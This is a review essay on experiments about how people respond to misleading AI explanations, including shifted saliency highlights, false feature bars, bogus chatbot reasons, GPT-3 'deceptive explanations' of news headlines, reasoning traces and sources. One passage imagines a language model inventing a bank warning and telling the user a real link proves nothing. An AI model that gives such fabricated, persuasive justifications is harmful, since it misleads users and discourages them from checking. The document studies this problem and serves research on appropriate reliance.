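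Participants who saw explanations reported more trust in SAL3, and Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations can create unwarranted trust. It is less clear whether participants relied on SAL3 too much, because the published analysis combines right and wrong predictions and so does not show whether people accepted more wrong advice or mainly more right advice. Some of the switching may have been reasonable. If 86% of similar patients have a low risk of stroke, that is evidence about this patient, whether or not SAL3 used it. In the stroke cases, both predictions that came with such a percentage were correct.

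It is also unclear whether this was uncritical trust, because participants could hardly have checked the predictions. The researchers deliberately chose cases without an obvious answer and described each measurement only briefly.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with data from 2022. A simulated system scored six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, and 218 people read each CV and gave their own score from 0 to 100. They could check the system's scores against the CVs, which were on the same page. The system's score was accurate for three applicants, according to a panel of six psychology graduates, and 40% too low for the other three.

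Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had supposedly affected the score. When the score was too low, the researchers lowered the bars to match. One applicant's final grade appeared as a strong disadvantage, although the CV showed it was above average. Hunsicker and colleagues expected such contradictions to alert people to the error.

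Participants noticed that something was wrong with the low scores. On average, their own ratings differed from the system's by 27 points when its score was too low and by 15 points when it was accurate. But participants who saw the false bars stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who saw no bars. When the scores were accurate, the bars made no detectable difference. The effect on wrong scores was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people departed from them. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be repeated.

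Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the presence of an explanation may have persuaded people, whatever it contained. Participants did rate their understanding of the system higher when they saw the bars, at 3.04 out of 5 instead of 2.58. But if presence alone were enough, the bars should also have drawn people closer to the accurate scores, and they did not. Participants may have read the false bars and at least partly believed them. Testing this would have required a group that saw the same low scores with accurate bars.

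Reported trust was about the same with and without the bars, whereas explanations had raised both trust and compliance in Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment.

### When the explanation itself varies

Both experiments compared a misleading explanation with no explanation, not with a correct one. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier experiments that compared incorrect explanations with correct ones. Morrison and colleagues had people identify birds with help from an AI, whose explanations were either correct or inconsistent with the picture. Incorrect explanations led to more wrong identifications, especially among people who were not bird experts, perhaps because they had less knowledge to check the explanations against. Cabitza and colleagues found something similar with logic puzzles.

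Spitzer and colleagues gave participants written explanations in a task about architectural styles, then tested them without the AI. Incorrect explanations impaired both their decisions with the AI and their later ability to classify buildings alone. The later impairment suggests that participants had not merely deferred to the AI, since they no longer had any advice to follow. They may have come to believe something false about the styles, or they may have missed what a correct explanation would have taught them.

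Baer and colleagues point out that people who see that an explanation contradicts the picture may lose confidence in the AI and reject correct advice. Their decisions with the AI then become less accurate because they did not comply. A lower score with false explanations is therefore not enough to show that people believed them, though this objection is weaker for Spitzer and colleagues' test without the AI.

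In their own experiment, Baer and colleagues removed the advice. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would assign each line to class A or class B. The AI classified each line by one short stretch, which had an added peak in class A and an added valley in class B. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly find the decisive stretch by eye. A coloured highlight was supposed to mark it.

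For one group, the highlight covered the decisive stretch exactly. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. The smaller the overlap, the less accurately the highlight showed what the AI had used. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's verdict after each, and then predicted its verdicts for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would have given 50% correct predictions.

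| Overlap of the highlight with the decisive stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's predictions were clearly worse with an overlap of 70% or 55% than with a correct highlight (100%). The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points. Predictions did not differ meaningfully between 55% and 70%. Baer and colleagues infer that the highlight is of little use below some threshold between 70% and 100%.

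False highlights mainly reduced the number of people who worked out what the AI was doing, and even a small error had this effect. The decisive stretch was 30 points long, and at 70% overlap the highlight still covered 21 of them. Yet no participant in the 70% or 55% group got more than 75% of the predictions right. With correct highlights, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, while many of the others stayed near chance.

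The experiment had no group without highlights, so it cannot show whether the shifted highlights misled people or just failed to help them. The lack of help seems more likely to explain most of the loss, because the researchers had designed the lines so that people would depend on the highlight. Participants without one would probably have been close to guessing too.

Many participants did not realise how little they had learned. In the 70% overlap group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% overlap group, compared with 59% of those shown correct highlights. Some may have given their ratings because they believed in a pattern they had found. At 70% overlap, 37 of the 50 participants named a pattern the AI did not use, such as the general trend of the line. But so did 31 of the 51 shown correct highlights, so false explanations were not the only source of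 false beliefs.

The experiment tested people's understanding of the AI, and its result may not carry over to decisions. In real use, a person usually sees the AI's verdict and knows something about the subject. If a map highlights slightly the wrong area, a radiologist may notice the lesion next to it. Baer and colleagues chose meaningless lines to exclude such knowledge.

### Reasons without content

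Empty explanations, such as a banner that mentions "features typical of suspicious messages", may also affect people. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested them under the name "placebic explanations". *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) reports that such explanations can have an effect on trust comparable to that of real ones, but this does not show that people comply with them.

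Spillner and colleagues' own experiment measured both. They had 80 people guess whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last, using the lyrics and 20 seconds of the music. Participants then saw the predictions of an AI called "ABBA-cadabra" and could revise their guesses. The AI did not exist, and the researchers had chosen its predictions so that half were wrong.

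Half of the participants also saw what the paper calls bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with how the prediction was made. The researchers picked a random line of the lyrics and had ChatGPT explain why it indicated a winner or a loser. These explanations had more content than placebic ones because they made claims about the song, but they were false about the basis of the advice.

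The bogus explanations had no detectable effect on decisions. Participants changed their guess in 8% of cases on average when the AI contradicted it, both with and without explanations. When the AI was wrong to contradict them, they switched in 7% of cases with explanations and 9% without. Seven people with explanations and ten without switched at least once.

These numbers do not show that bogus explanations are harmless, because people in both groups rarely followed the AI. With 40 people per group and so few switches, the study could have missed even a fairly large relative effect. The groups also differed by chance before anyone saw the AI's predictions. The participants who would later receive explanations had taken longer and guessed 70% of the songs correctly, compared with 63% in the other group, so they may have had better reasons to keep their answers.

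The participants stuck to their guesses without having seen through the explanations. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, and no participant remarked on this, although they had been told that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. Most of the 23 people who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, and one noticed that some contradicted each other. The group with explanations also rated its trust in the AI slightly higher, though only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire.

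### When do people resist?

The Eurovision study and the experiment with SAL3 both used a system that was right half of the time and gave reasons that had nothing to do with its predictions, and both asked for people's own answers first. Yet people changed their answers several times as often when SAL3 contradicted them, even without explanations. The most likely cause is that people who have heard a song have an opinion of it, whereas few people have an opinion about the concentration of solids in a water sample. This fits Sadeghi and colleagues' finding that participants who were sure of their answer rarely gave it up, with or without an explanation. But the studies also differed in other ways. For instance, Spillner and colleagues had people complete all ten guesses before they saw any advice, which may have made them more attached to their answers.

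Sadeghi and colleagues argue more generally that explanations have little influence on trust when people can easily judge the answer themselves, since reading the explanation is then no easier than doing the task. They cite a study by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants reported ignoring the AI up to three times as often when judging the tone of a review as when answering law-school admission questions. This would also explain why saliency maps made no difference when people only had to say whether an everyday object matched its label. But in one study in Müller's review, maps did harm when laypeople had to tell apart closely related species or breeds in images that were especially hard to classify. Müller suggests that these participants did not know the animals and that the maps nudged them towards the AI's wrong answers.

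People who can judge an AI's answer can't necessarily judge its explanation. Baer and colleagues cite studies with conflicting results. In some, explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, while in others, nonsensical ones lowered it. The results may differ partly because some faults were easier to see. Readers can tell that an explanation is wrong when it mentions a red beak and the bird's beak is yellow, but they couldn't see that SAL3 had ignored the figures it quoted. Even when a fault is visible, people don't always resist the explanation. Hunsicker and colleagues' participants could have compared the false bars with the CV, and Chu and colleagues found that faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust in the age-guessing AI.

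Sadeghi and colleagues also cite a well-known case in which an explanation lowered trust. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) showed people a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background, and participants trusted it less once an explanation revealed this. The explanation described the classifier accurately, but snow is a poor reason for calling an animal a wolf. SAL3's explanations made people trust the system more, even though they described it falsely. People seem to have judged both kinds of explanation by whether the reason made sense for the case in front of them.

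That standard can also lead them to reject correct advice. The classifier correctly labeled the wolves in the snow, so a participant who rejected the label because of the snow would have been wrong about the picture. They would still have been right to expect the classifier to fail on a dog in the snow.

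## Do people follow false explanations written by language models?

A language model can nearly always produce a plausible reason, even for a wrong answer. Suppose a model had written the mail program's banner about the bank's new address as a full paragraph. It might add that the bank warned customers about this address last month, though the bank may never have done so. It might also say that a link to the bank's real site proves nothing, because fraudsters mix real links with forged ones. This would give the customer a reason to skip the check that could have shown her the notice was genuine.

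Invented facts are harder to check than a misplaced highlight. The customer can look up an address, but she can only discover that the bank never sent a warning by searching for one and finding nothing. An argument can also mislead without invented facts. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, imagine a chatbot that blames climate change on vaccine production and names two technical processes, lyophilization and chromatography. Manufacturers use both, but there is no evidence that either causes significant emissions.

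*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" to mean the supporting details that a chatbot gives with an answer, whether or not they reflect how the model arrived at it. The experiments with language models therefore mostly concern explanations that support a wrong answer, not ones that misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

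### Does a false argument add anything to a wrong verdict?

Danry and colleagues had 589 Americans judge 20 news headlines each. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), received feedback from an AI system and could then change their rating. About half of the participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", while the others also saw an explanation. Around half of the verdicts were wrong, and the researchers call these verdicts and their explanations deceptive.

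The explanations came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers had it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for every headline, so it produced explanations for both verdicts. They generated several versions and showed participants those that matched the headline most closely and repeated themselves least. They also checked the truth and logic of each selected explanation.

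*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a false headline claiming that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour for the "Abortion Without Apology" campaign, with a stop in Raleigh. These details made the explanation read like a news report, and nothing on the screen contradicted them.

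The regression model in the 2025 paper implies these average ratings after the feedback:

| Headlines | Right verdict | Right verdict with explanation | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The wrong verdict accounted for most of the effect. Without any explanation, a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01, compared with a right verdict. Adding a deceptive explanation increased each effect by a quarter of a point. Danry and colleagues report a further fall of 0.72 points for true headlines, which makes the explanation's effect look larger than it was. That figure is an interaction term, which has to be added to other terms in the regression to give the actual difference.

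A quarter of a point was still enough to change which headlines people believed more. When people saw only the wrong verdicts, they found the true headlines slightly more believable than the false ones, but when the wrong verdicts came with explanations, they found the false headlines more believable.

Another 610 people judged trivia statements instead of headlines. Wrong verdicts moved their ratings even more, by 1.19 points on false statements and 1.38 on true ones, but the explanations made no significant difference. People may have had such weak opinions about the trivia that the verdict was enough to sway them. The trivia results also call for some caution, because the 2024 version lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement. Flight recorders are orange, so the "deceptive" explanation for this item, which mentions bright orange paint, was correct, and the "honest"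 one about matte black paint was false.

The paper's title refers to a different comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible, as they are for the spread of false news. But people may simply have had more room to move towards the deceptive explanations. Someone who had correctly rated a true headline at 4 could move only one point towards an honest explanation but three points towards a deceptive one. The analysis, which the researchers had not preregistered, also left out people who saw only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether wrong verdicts alone would have moved ratings further than right ones. The comparison with bare verdicts is better evidence of the explanations' effect.

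Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning their statements could all be true and the verdict still false. For instance, GPT-3's argument that the television network Newsmax was planning to expand mentioned its support for Donald Trump and its hiring of his former campaign manager, neither of which shows that it planned to expand. Invalid explanations of false headlines were less persuasive than valid ones (p = 0.02). According to the regression table, the difference was about a quarter of a point, roughly as much as adding an explanation at all. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

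This result suggests that some participants read the explanations and thought about them, because an explanation's logic couldn't affect someone who noticed only that an explanation was there. The evidence is weak, though, because validity had a significant effect for false headlines but not for true headlines or trivia.

Participants who reported more trust in the AI were also swayed more by wrong verdicts given without an explanation, but trust made no detectable difference to how much an explanation added. So a good deal of the verdict's effect may come from people accepting it unchecked, while the explanation's additional effect looks more like people reading it and being persuaded. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers did not record whether people read the explanations or looked anything up. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-3, so the sizes of these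 effects are a poor guide to current systems.

### When readers cannot solve the problem

Many participants in Danry and colleagues' study probably had some idea of whether a headline was true, but those in Palod and colleagues' study had little except the explanation to judge by. They were high-school graduates assessing answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged whether each of eight answers was correct. Four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

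The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that generates a long series of intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. One group of 25 people saw only the answer, and a second group also saw the trace. A third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, similar to what commercial chatbots display. A fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it, all written by another model, DeepSeek V3.

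The last column of the table gives sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, calculated from the acceptance rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
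| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and supporting arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation. Their figures don't support this, because false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. They suggest that these participants couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, which is plausible given the group's sensitivity of 0.16. But it also means the explanations gave the other groups some useful information.

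The paper describes reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative, which also seems too harsh. People who saw a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their judgements were as accurate overall as those of people who saw arguments on both sides (60.4%). Only the supporting argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by four percentage points, which is well within the range of chance because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers.

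Showing people arguments for and against the answer produced the lowest false trust and the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. This might help because a language model can write a supporting argument for any answer, so the existence of one isn't evidence that the answer is right. Objections can point to a real mistake if the answer is wrong, but must rely on something trivial or invented if it is right. Someone who can't solve the problem may still notice which side has the better argument. Palod and colleagues compare this to peer review, in which an editor weighs the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers have listed.

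The objections may also have simply made people more cautious. People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers 11 percentage points less often than those who saw only a supporting argument, but they also accepted right answers 6 points less often. Their sensitivity was only slightly higher (0.54 versus 0.44), and each value has a standard error of almost 0.2.

When participants said they did not know how to solve a problem, the supporting argument was the least useful kind of explanation. They judged 47% of the answers correctly without an explanation, 51% with a supporting argument, and 57% to 59% with a trace, a summary or arguments on both sides.

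Yet participants rated 83% of the supporting arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. DeepSeek V3 wrote the supporting arguments after a different model had produced the answers. The reasoning traces are not necessarily faithful either, but R1 at least generated them on the way to its answers.

People accepted 87% of the answers whose trace they rated helpful and 36% of those whose trace they did not. This difference would be surprising if they had ignored the traces. However, they rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. The study suggests that people were persuaded by reading the traces rather than trusting them uncritically, since most of these participants could do little more than read and compare the arguments.

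### When people know something the AI does not

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, gave participants a good reason to overrule the AI. In the online experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers and decided whether to hire 40 fictitious candidates. They saw ratings of education and experience for every candidate, and for the last 20 they also saw a rating of personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined the correct decision. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

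Participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. Another saw a brief version of the model's reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three lines of thought that reached the same conclusion. For the last 20 candidates, the reasoning left out the most important fact, though it wasn't necessarily false.

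| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the personality rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in every group overruled the AI more often once they knew something it did not. But those who saw reasoning overruled it for about 18% of the candidates, compared with 23% for those who saw none. Chen and colleagues describe agreement with the AI as trust, though it measures compliance.

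Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning kept people from using their own knowledge, because the personality rating improved accuracy less when people saw the reasoning. However, they also report that the reasoning slightly improved decisions about the first 20 candidates, when the AI was a better judge than the participants. This higher starting point made the later gain smaller, so not all of the reduction reflects worse decisions later on. The lower rate of overruling is more direct evidence that people made less use of what they knew.

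The reasoning probably had this effect even on people who had looked at the evidence. The ratings were a few numbers on the screen, and every participant had made a decision from them before the AI's recommendation appeared. The reasoning may have led some to give the personality rating less weight, or to doubt the rule they had worked out from ten earlier hiring decisions. It is less certain whether they followed the argument. The text appeared word by word to encourage reading, but the long version had no more influence than the brief one. The first few lines may have been convincing enough, or people may have been impressed that the AI had reasoned at all.

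### When the evidence is one click away

Chatbots increasingly provide links to sources, which lets users check their answers. Kim and colleagues studied the effect of these links by having 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses using ChatGPT and the search chatbot Perplexity. The responses varied in whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links.

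Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made people more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations, and less likely to accept wrong ones.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People accepted the answers with these explanations less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or with none. This suggests that at least some people read the explanations, because they had to read them to notice a contradiction. The effect of invalid logic in Danry and colleagues' experiment suggests the same. But with only three such explanations, the particular questions may also have affected the result.

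*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that participants opened one or more of the links in only 22% to 28% of cases. Warren and colleagues suspect that the links worked mainly by making the response look credible. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but it should have led them to accept more wrong answers too. The minority who opened a link may have discovered the error often enough to lower the average acceptance of wrong answers. Leaving the links unopened comes closer to uncritical trust than anything in the other experiments, although some of these people may have relied on their own knowledge or already decided to reject the answer.

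Warren and colleagues made checking easier when they had 208 people evaluate a fact-checking system based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. Participants saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as its construction required. Each claim came with the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents it had used. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the documents on the same page before choosing between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research".

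One group also saw an explanation that justified the verdict with quotations from the documents. A second group saw an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third saw one that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No real explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
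| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Said they had used the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| Said they had used the documents | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |

The last two rows give the share of decisions for which participants named the explanation or the documents as a basis. Participants could name more than one basis for a decision.

People who saw a real explanation were much less likely to open every document, so the explanations reduced checking. But they didn't detectably increase the use of wrong verdicts. Perhaps the quotations gave people enough evidence to judge many of the claims. If so, people were relying on passages the model had selected, which would be narrow checking if the rest of the document contradicted those passages. The data on which documents people opened can't settle this, because people may open a document without reading it.

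Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to overreliance when people have access to the evidence. This would fit with Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people rarely opened the sources and explanations made them more likely to accept wrong answers. A false argument is plausibly less dangerous when the text it misrepresents is on the same page. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. However, every group in Warren and colleagues' experiment had the documents, so it doesn't show what would have happened without them. People could also choose "Do more research" without having found anything wrong, which may have encouraged caution.

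Trust was weakly related to these kinds of behaviour. People who reported more trust in the system said they had used its explanations more often (r = 0.26) and the documents less often (r = −0.29), but trust accounted for only 7% of the variation in the use of explanations and 8% in the use of documents. Both measures of use were self-reported and separate from the record of which documents people opened.

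Because the researchers asked about trust at the end, the correlations could reflect trust affecting checking, checking affecting trust, or both. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Another considered the AI less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence, which a person can discover only by checking the evidence.

The published results on whether trust predicts use of the AI's advice are contradictory. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, gives a correlation of 0.425 across all participants, meaning that those with more trust used the AI's verdicts more often. But the reported correlations within the three groups are all negative, at −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. The groups differed too little in trust and use of advice for three negative correlations to produce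 a positive one overall. At least one set of figures is therefore probably wrong, perhaps because a scale was reversed, so the study is weak evidence that trust and compliance go together.

### Do people notice that they were influenced?

People's reports of how much an explanation influenced them don't always match their behaviour, which is unsurprising because they can't observe what they would have decided without it. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people given real explanations said they had based about 60% of their decisions on them, yet they used the AI's verdicts about as often as people given no explanation. The third group said they had based 34% of their decisions on the explanation, though it contained only the verdict and the percentage.

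These people may have overstated how much the explanations influenced them. Or the explanations may have led some people to accept a verdict and others to reject one, so the effects cancelled out on average.

Kim and colleagues' participants were also more confident in their answers, and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, when the response included an explanation. Someone misled by a false explanation may therefore see less reason to check it.

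Danry and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about the topic of each headline. When the AI gave no explanation, participants who rated their knowledge higher believed false headlines slightly less, even if the AI called them true. With deceptive explanations, this small advantage nearly disappeared. The researchers report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable were more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines, but the effect in their regression table is milder than that suggests. Participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a deceptive explanation may have made some of them feel well informed. A tendency to reflect before answering, measured with a short test, gave no detectable protection either.

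*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) examined more directly whether students know how much they rely on AI. Students at a Chinese university answered 24 questions on reasoning, data and the credibility of claims. They answered each question, consulted GPT-5.4 in a chat of up to three turns, then answered again. Among the 114 who could use the chat freely, the average student accepted 62.4% of the model's wrong recommendations. After each question, the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, and Ren compared these ratings with how often their final answers matched its recommendation.

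Ren concludes that students often misjudged how much they relied on the AI, but the published numbers are inconsistent. Ren reports that the final answers matched the AI's recommendation in 59% of cases, that the AI was right 66.3% of the time, and that students answered 72.4% of the questions correctly. Combined with how often students accepted wrong advice, the two accuracy figures imply a match in at least 80% of cases, even if every student who rejected a wrong recommendation then found the right answer.

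Even if the numbers were correct, the comparison would have another limitation. Ren converted both measures to standard scores, which show only where a student stands relative to the participants' average. If all students had underestimated the AI's influence by the same amount, their awareness would have looked perfect.

On average, the students rated the AI's influence at 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they were aware of it. They also ended up more confident than students who had worked without AI, at 76 points out of 100 compared with 68. A student can recognise that an argument changed her mind without realising that it misled her, because learning something from a correct explanation feels much the same.

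## Do people who follow a misplaced highlight check it first?

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023; peer-reviewed journal version 2024) reports two experiments in which people inspected pictures of chocolate bars with help from an AI that sometimes highlighted the wrong bar. Eye tracking recorded where they looked, which their decisions and later accounts could not show. Participants who were misled had often looked at the highlighted bar and seen that it was intact, but then spent too little time on the other bars.

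### The inspection task

Each experiment had 30 participants, mostly students. Each picture showed a chocolate mould with 81 bars in three rows. Either all the bars were intact or one had a small fault, such as a scratch or an air bubble. Participants pressed one key if the chocolate was faulty and another if it was okay. They had five seconds per picture, or about 60 milliseconds per bar.

Before each picture, a screen showed the AI's verdict for one and a half seconds, either "Machine Learning: chocolate is faulty!" or "Machine Learning: chocolate is okay!" In one block of trials, participants had only this verdict to help them. In the other, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves, without a real AI, so they could control how often each kind of error occurred.

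| Kind of trial | The mould | Verdict | Red box (in the block with highlights) | Trials per block, Experiment 1 | Trials per block, Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detection | One fault | Faulty | On the fault | 42 | 70 |
| Correct rejection | No fault | Okay | None | 21 | 35 |
| Miss | One fault | Okay | None | 9 | 15 |
| False alarm | No fault | Faulty | On an intact bar | 9 | 15 |
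| Misplaced highlight | One fault | Faulty | On an intact bar, away from the fault | 9 | 15 |

"Miss" and "false alarm" refer here to the AI's errors, not the participant's. Müller and colleagues describe the system as 70% accurate because they count a misplaced highlight as an error, though its verdict was correct in 80% of trials. They did not tell participants how accurate the system was or suggest how to use it.

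In the block without highlights, the trials that matched the "misplaced highlight" trials had a faulty mould and a correct verdict but no box. These trials show how often people overlooked a fault when no box drew their attention elsewhere.

Experiment 1 used six kinds of fault, some much easier to see than others, on an unevenly lit mould. Participants also inspected some moulds without AI, which may have got them used to searching for themselves. Experiment 2 had no blocks without AI and used only fractures, the hardest fault to see. The researchers also copied one bar to all the other positions to make the lighting uniform. They replaced four participants, including one who fell asleep and one who judged the AI instead of the chocolate.

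### What each way of checking predicts

When a highlight is misplaced, uncritical trust leads to the right answer, because the verdict is "faulty" and the mould is faulty. A participant who accepts the verdict without looking will be correct, and so will one who sees the red box and assumes it contains a fault. The highlight can cause an error only if the participant doubts it.

| | Accepts the verdict blindly | Checks only the highlight | Searches the whole mould |
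| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer with a misplaced highlight | Faulty (right) | Okay (wrong) | Faulty (right), if she notices the fault |
| Time with a misplaced highlight | Very short | Short | At least as long as without a highlight |
| Gaze with a misplaced highlight | Need not reach the box or the fault | Reaches the box but not the rest of the mould | Reaches the fault about as often as without a highlight |
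| Answer with a false alarm | Faulty (wrong) | Okay (right) | Okay (right) |
| Time with a false alarm | Very short | Short | Long |

The table describes pure cases, and a participant could fall between them, for example by checking the box and then searching a few more bars. In a miss there is no box to check, so a participant who checks only the highlight could either accept the "okay" verdict or search the mould.

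Müller and colleagues expected people to check the box, find it empty and stop searching too soon, so they predicted faster answers and more errors with misplaced highlights. They thought blind acceptance was unlikely because people in earlier experiments had usually cross-checked a system when they could. They also pointed out that errors and response times alone would be hard to interpret. If the highlight did not change the total time, for instance, participants might have ignored it or spent time on the box that they would otherwise have spent on other bars.

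### More errors and less searching

In Experiment 2, participants passed 54.1% of the faulty moulds with a misplaced highlight, compared with 29.3% when they saw the same verdict without a highlight. This matched the prediction about errors. Participants took about three seconds on average, and contrary to the prediction about speed, the highlight made no significant difference to the total time.

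The misplaced highlight did change where participants looked. They spent 1.6 seconds looking at parts of the mould outside the fault and the highlight, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no highlight. They also looked at the fault less often. The eye tracker recorded at least one fixation (a moment when the eyes rest on one spot) on the fault in 53.6% of trials with a misplaced highlight, compared with 74.9% of the matching trials without one.

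| Experiment 2 | Without highlights | With highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors, misplaced highlights | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Errors, correct detections | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Errors, misses | 43.1% | About 51% |
| Fault fixated, misplaced highlights | 74.9% | 53.6% |
| Fault fixated, correct detections | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Fault fixated, misses | 68.9% | 68.4% |
| Time on the rest of the mould, misplaced highlights | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |
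| Time on the rest of the mould, false alarms | 3.9 s | 2.1 s |

(The figure of 51% is calculated from the error rate without highlights and the average of the two conditions, 47.0%.)

When the AI wrongly called a mould okay and no box appeared, participants fixated the fault just as often as they did in the block without highlights. They fixated it less often only when a box drew attention to the wrong place. The shorter search therefore doesn't seem to come from participants becoming less careful in general because they had an AI that could point to faults, since that should also have reduced fixations when no box appeared.

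With false alarms, an empty box also shortened the search, from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds, but this did little harm. The mould was intact, so a participant who found nothing in the box and stopped was right to answer "okay". Participants made errors in 8.1% of these trials on average across the two blocks, and highlights made answers faster without significantly changing this rate. Müller and colleagues had expected false alarms to do little harm because the pictures contained no harmless marks that people could mistake for faults. False alarms had caused more trouble in several older experiments on visual cues, where targets were harder to recognise.

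The low error rate also suggests that blind acceptance of "faulty" verdicts was uncommon. False alarms and misplaced highlights both begin with a red verdict and a box around an intact bar, so a participant can't tell them apart until she looks inside the box. If she often accepted such verdicts without looking, she would accept false alarms too, and each of those would be an error. The average error rate was 8.1%.

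Correct highlights reduced errors by more than misplaced ones increased them. Participants overlooked 1.9% of faults when the box was on the fault, compared with 32.7% when there was no box. In a block of 150 moulds, correct highlights prevented about 22 errors per person, while misplaced ones caused about four. Overall, participants made errors in 12.5% of trials with highlights and 24.3% of trials without them, and they answered more than a second faster with highlights.

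In these experiments, highlights improved accuracy only when both the AI's verdict and the highlight were right. The project's researchers had expected explanations to improve accuracy when the AI was wrong, according to a summary of the grant by the German research foundation DFG. Similarly, in Müller's later review, saliency maps rarely helped people judge an image unless the AI's prediction was correct.

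Experiment 1 showed the same pattern, but weaker. Highlights reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% overall and shortened the average response from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. With misplaced highlights, the total time again did not change significantly, but participants spent less of it on the rest of the mould. The error rate in these trials, averaged over the blocks with and without highlights, was about half that in Experiment 2. Many of the faults in Experiment 1 were easy to see, so participants could notice them without much searching.

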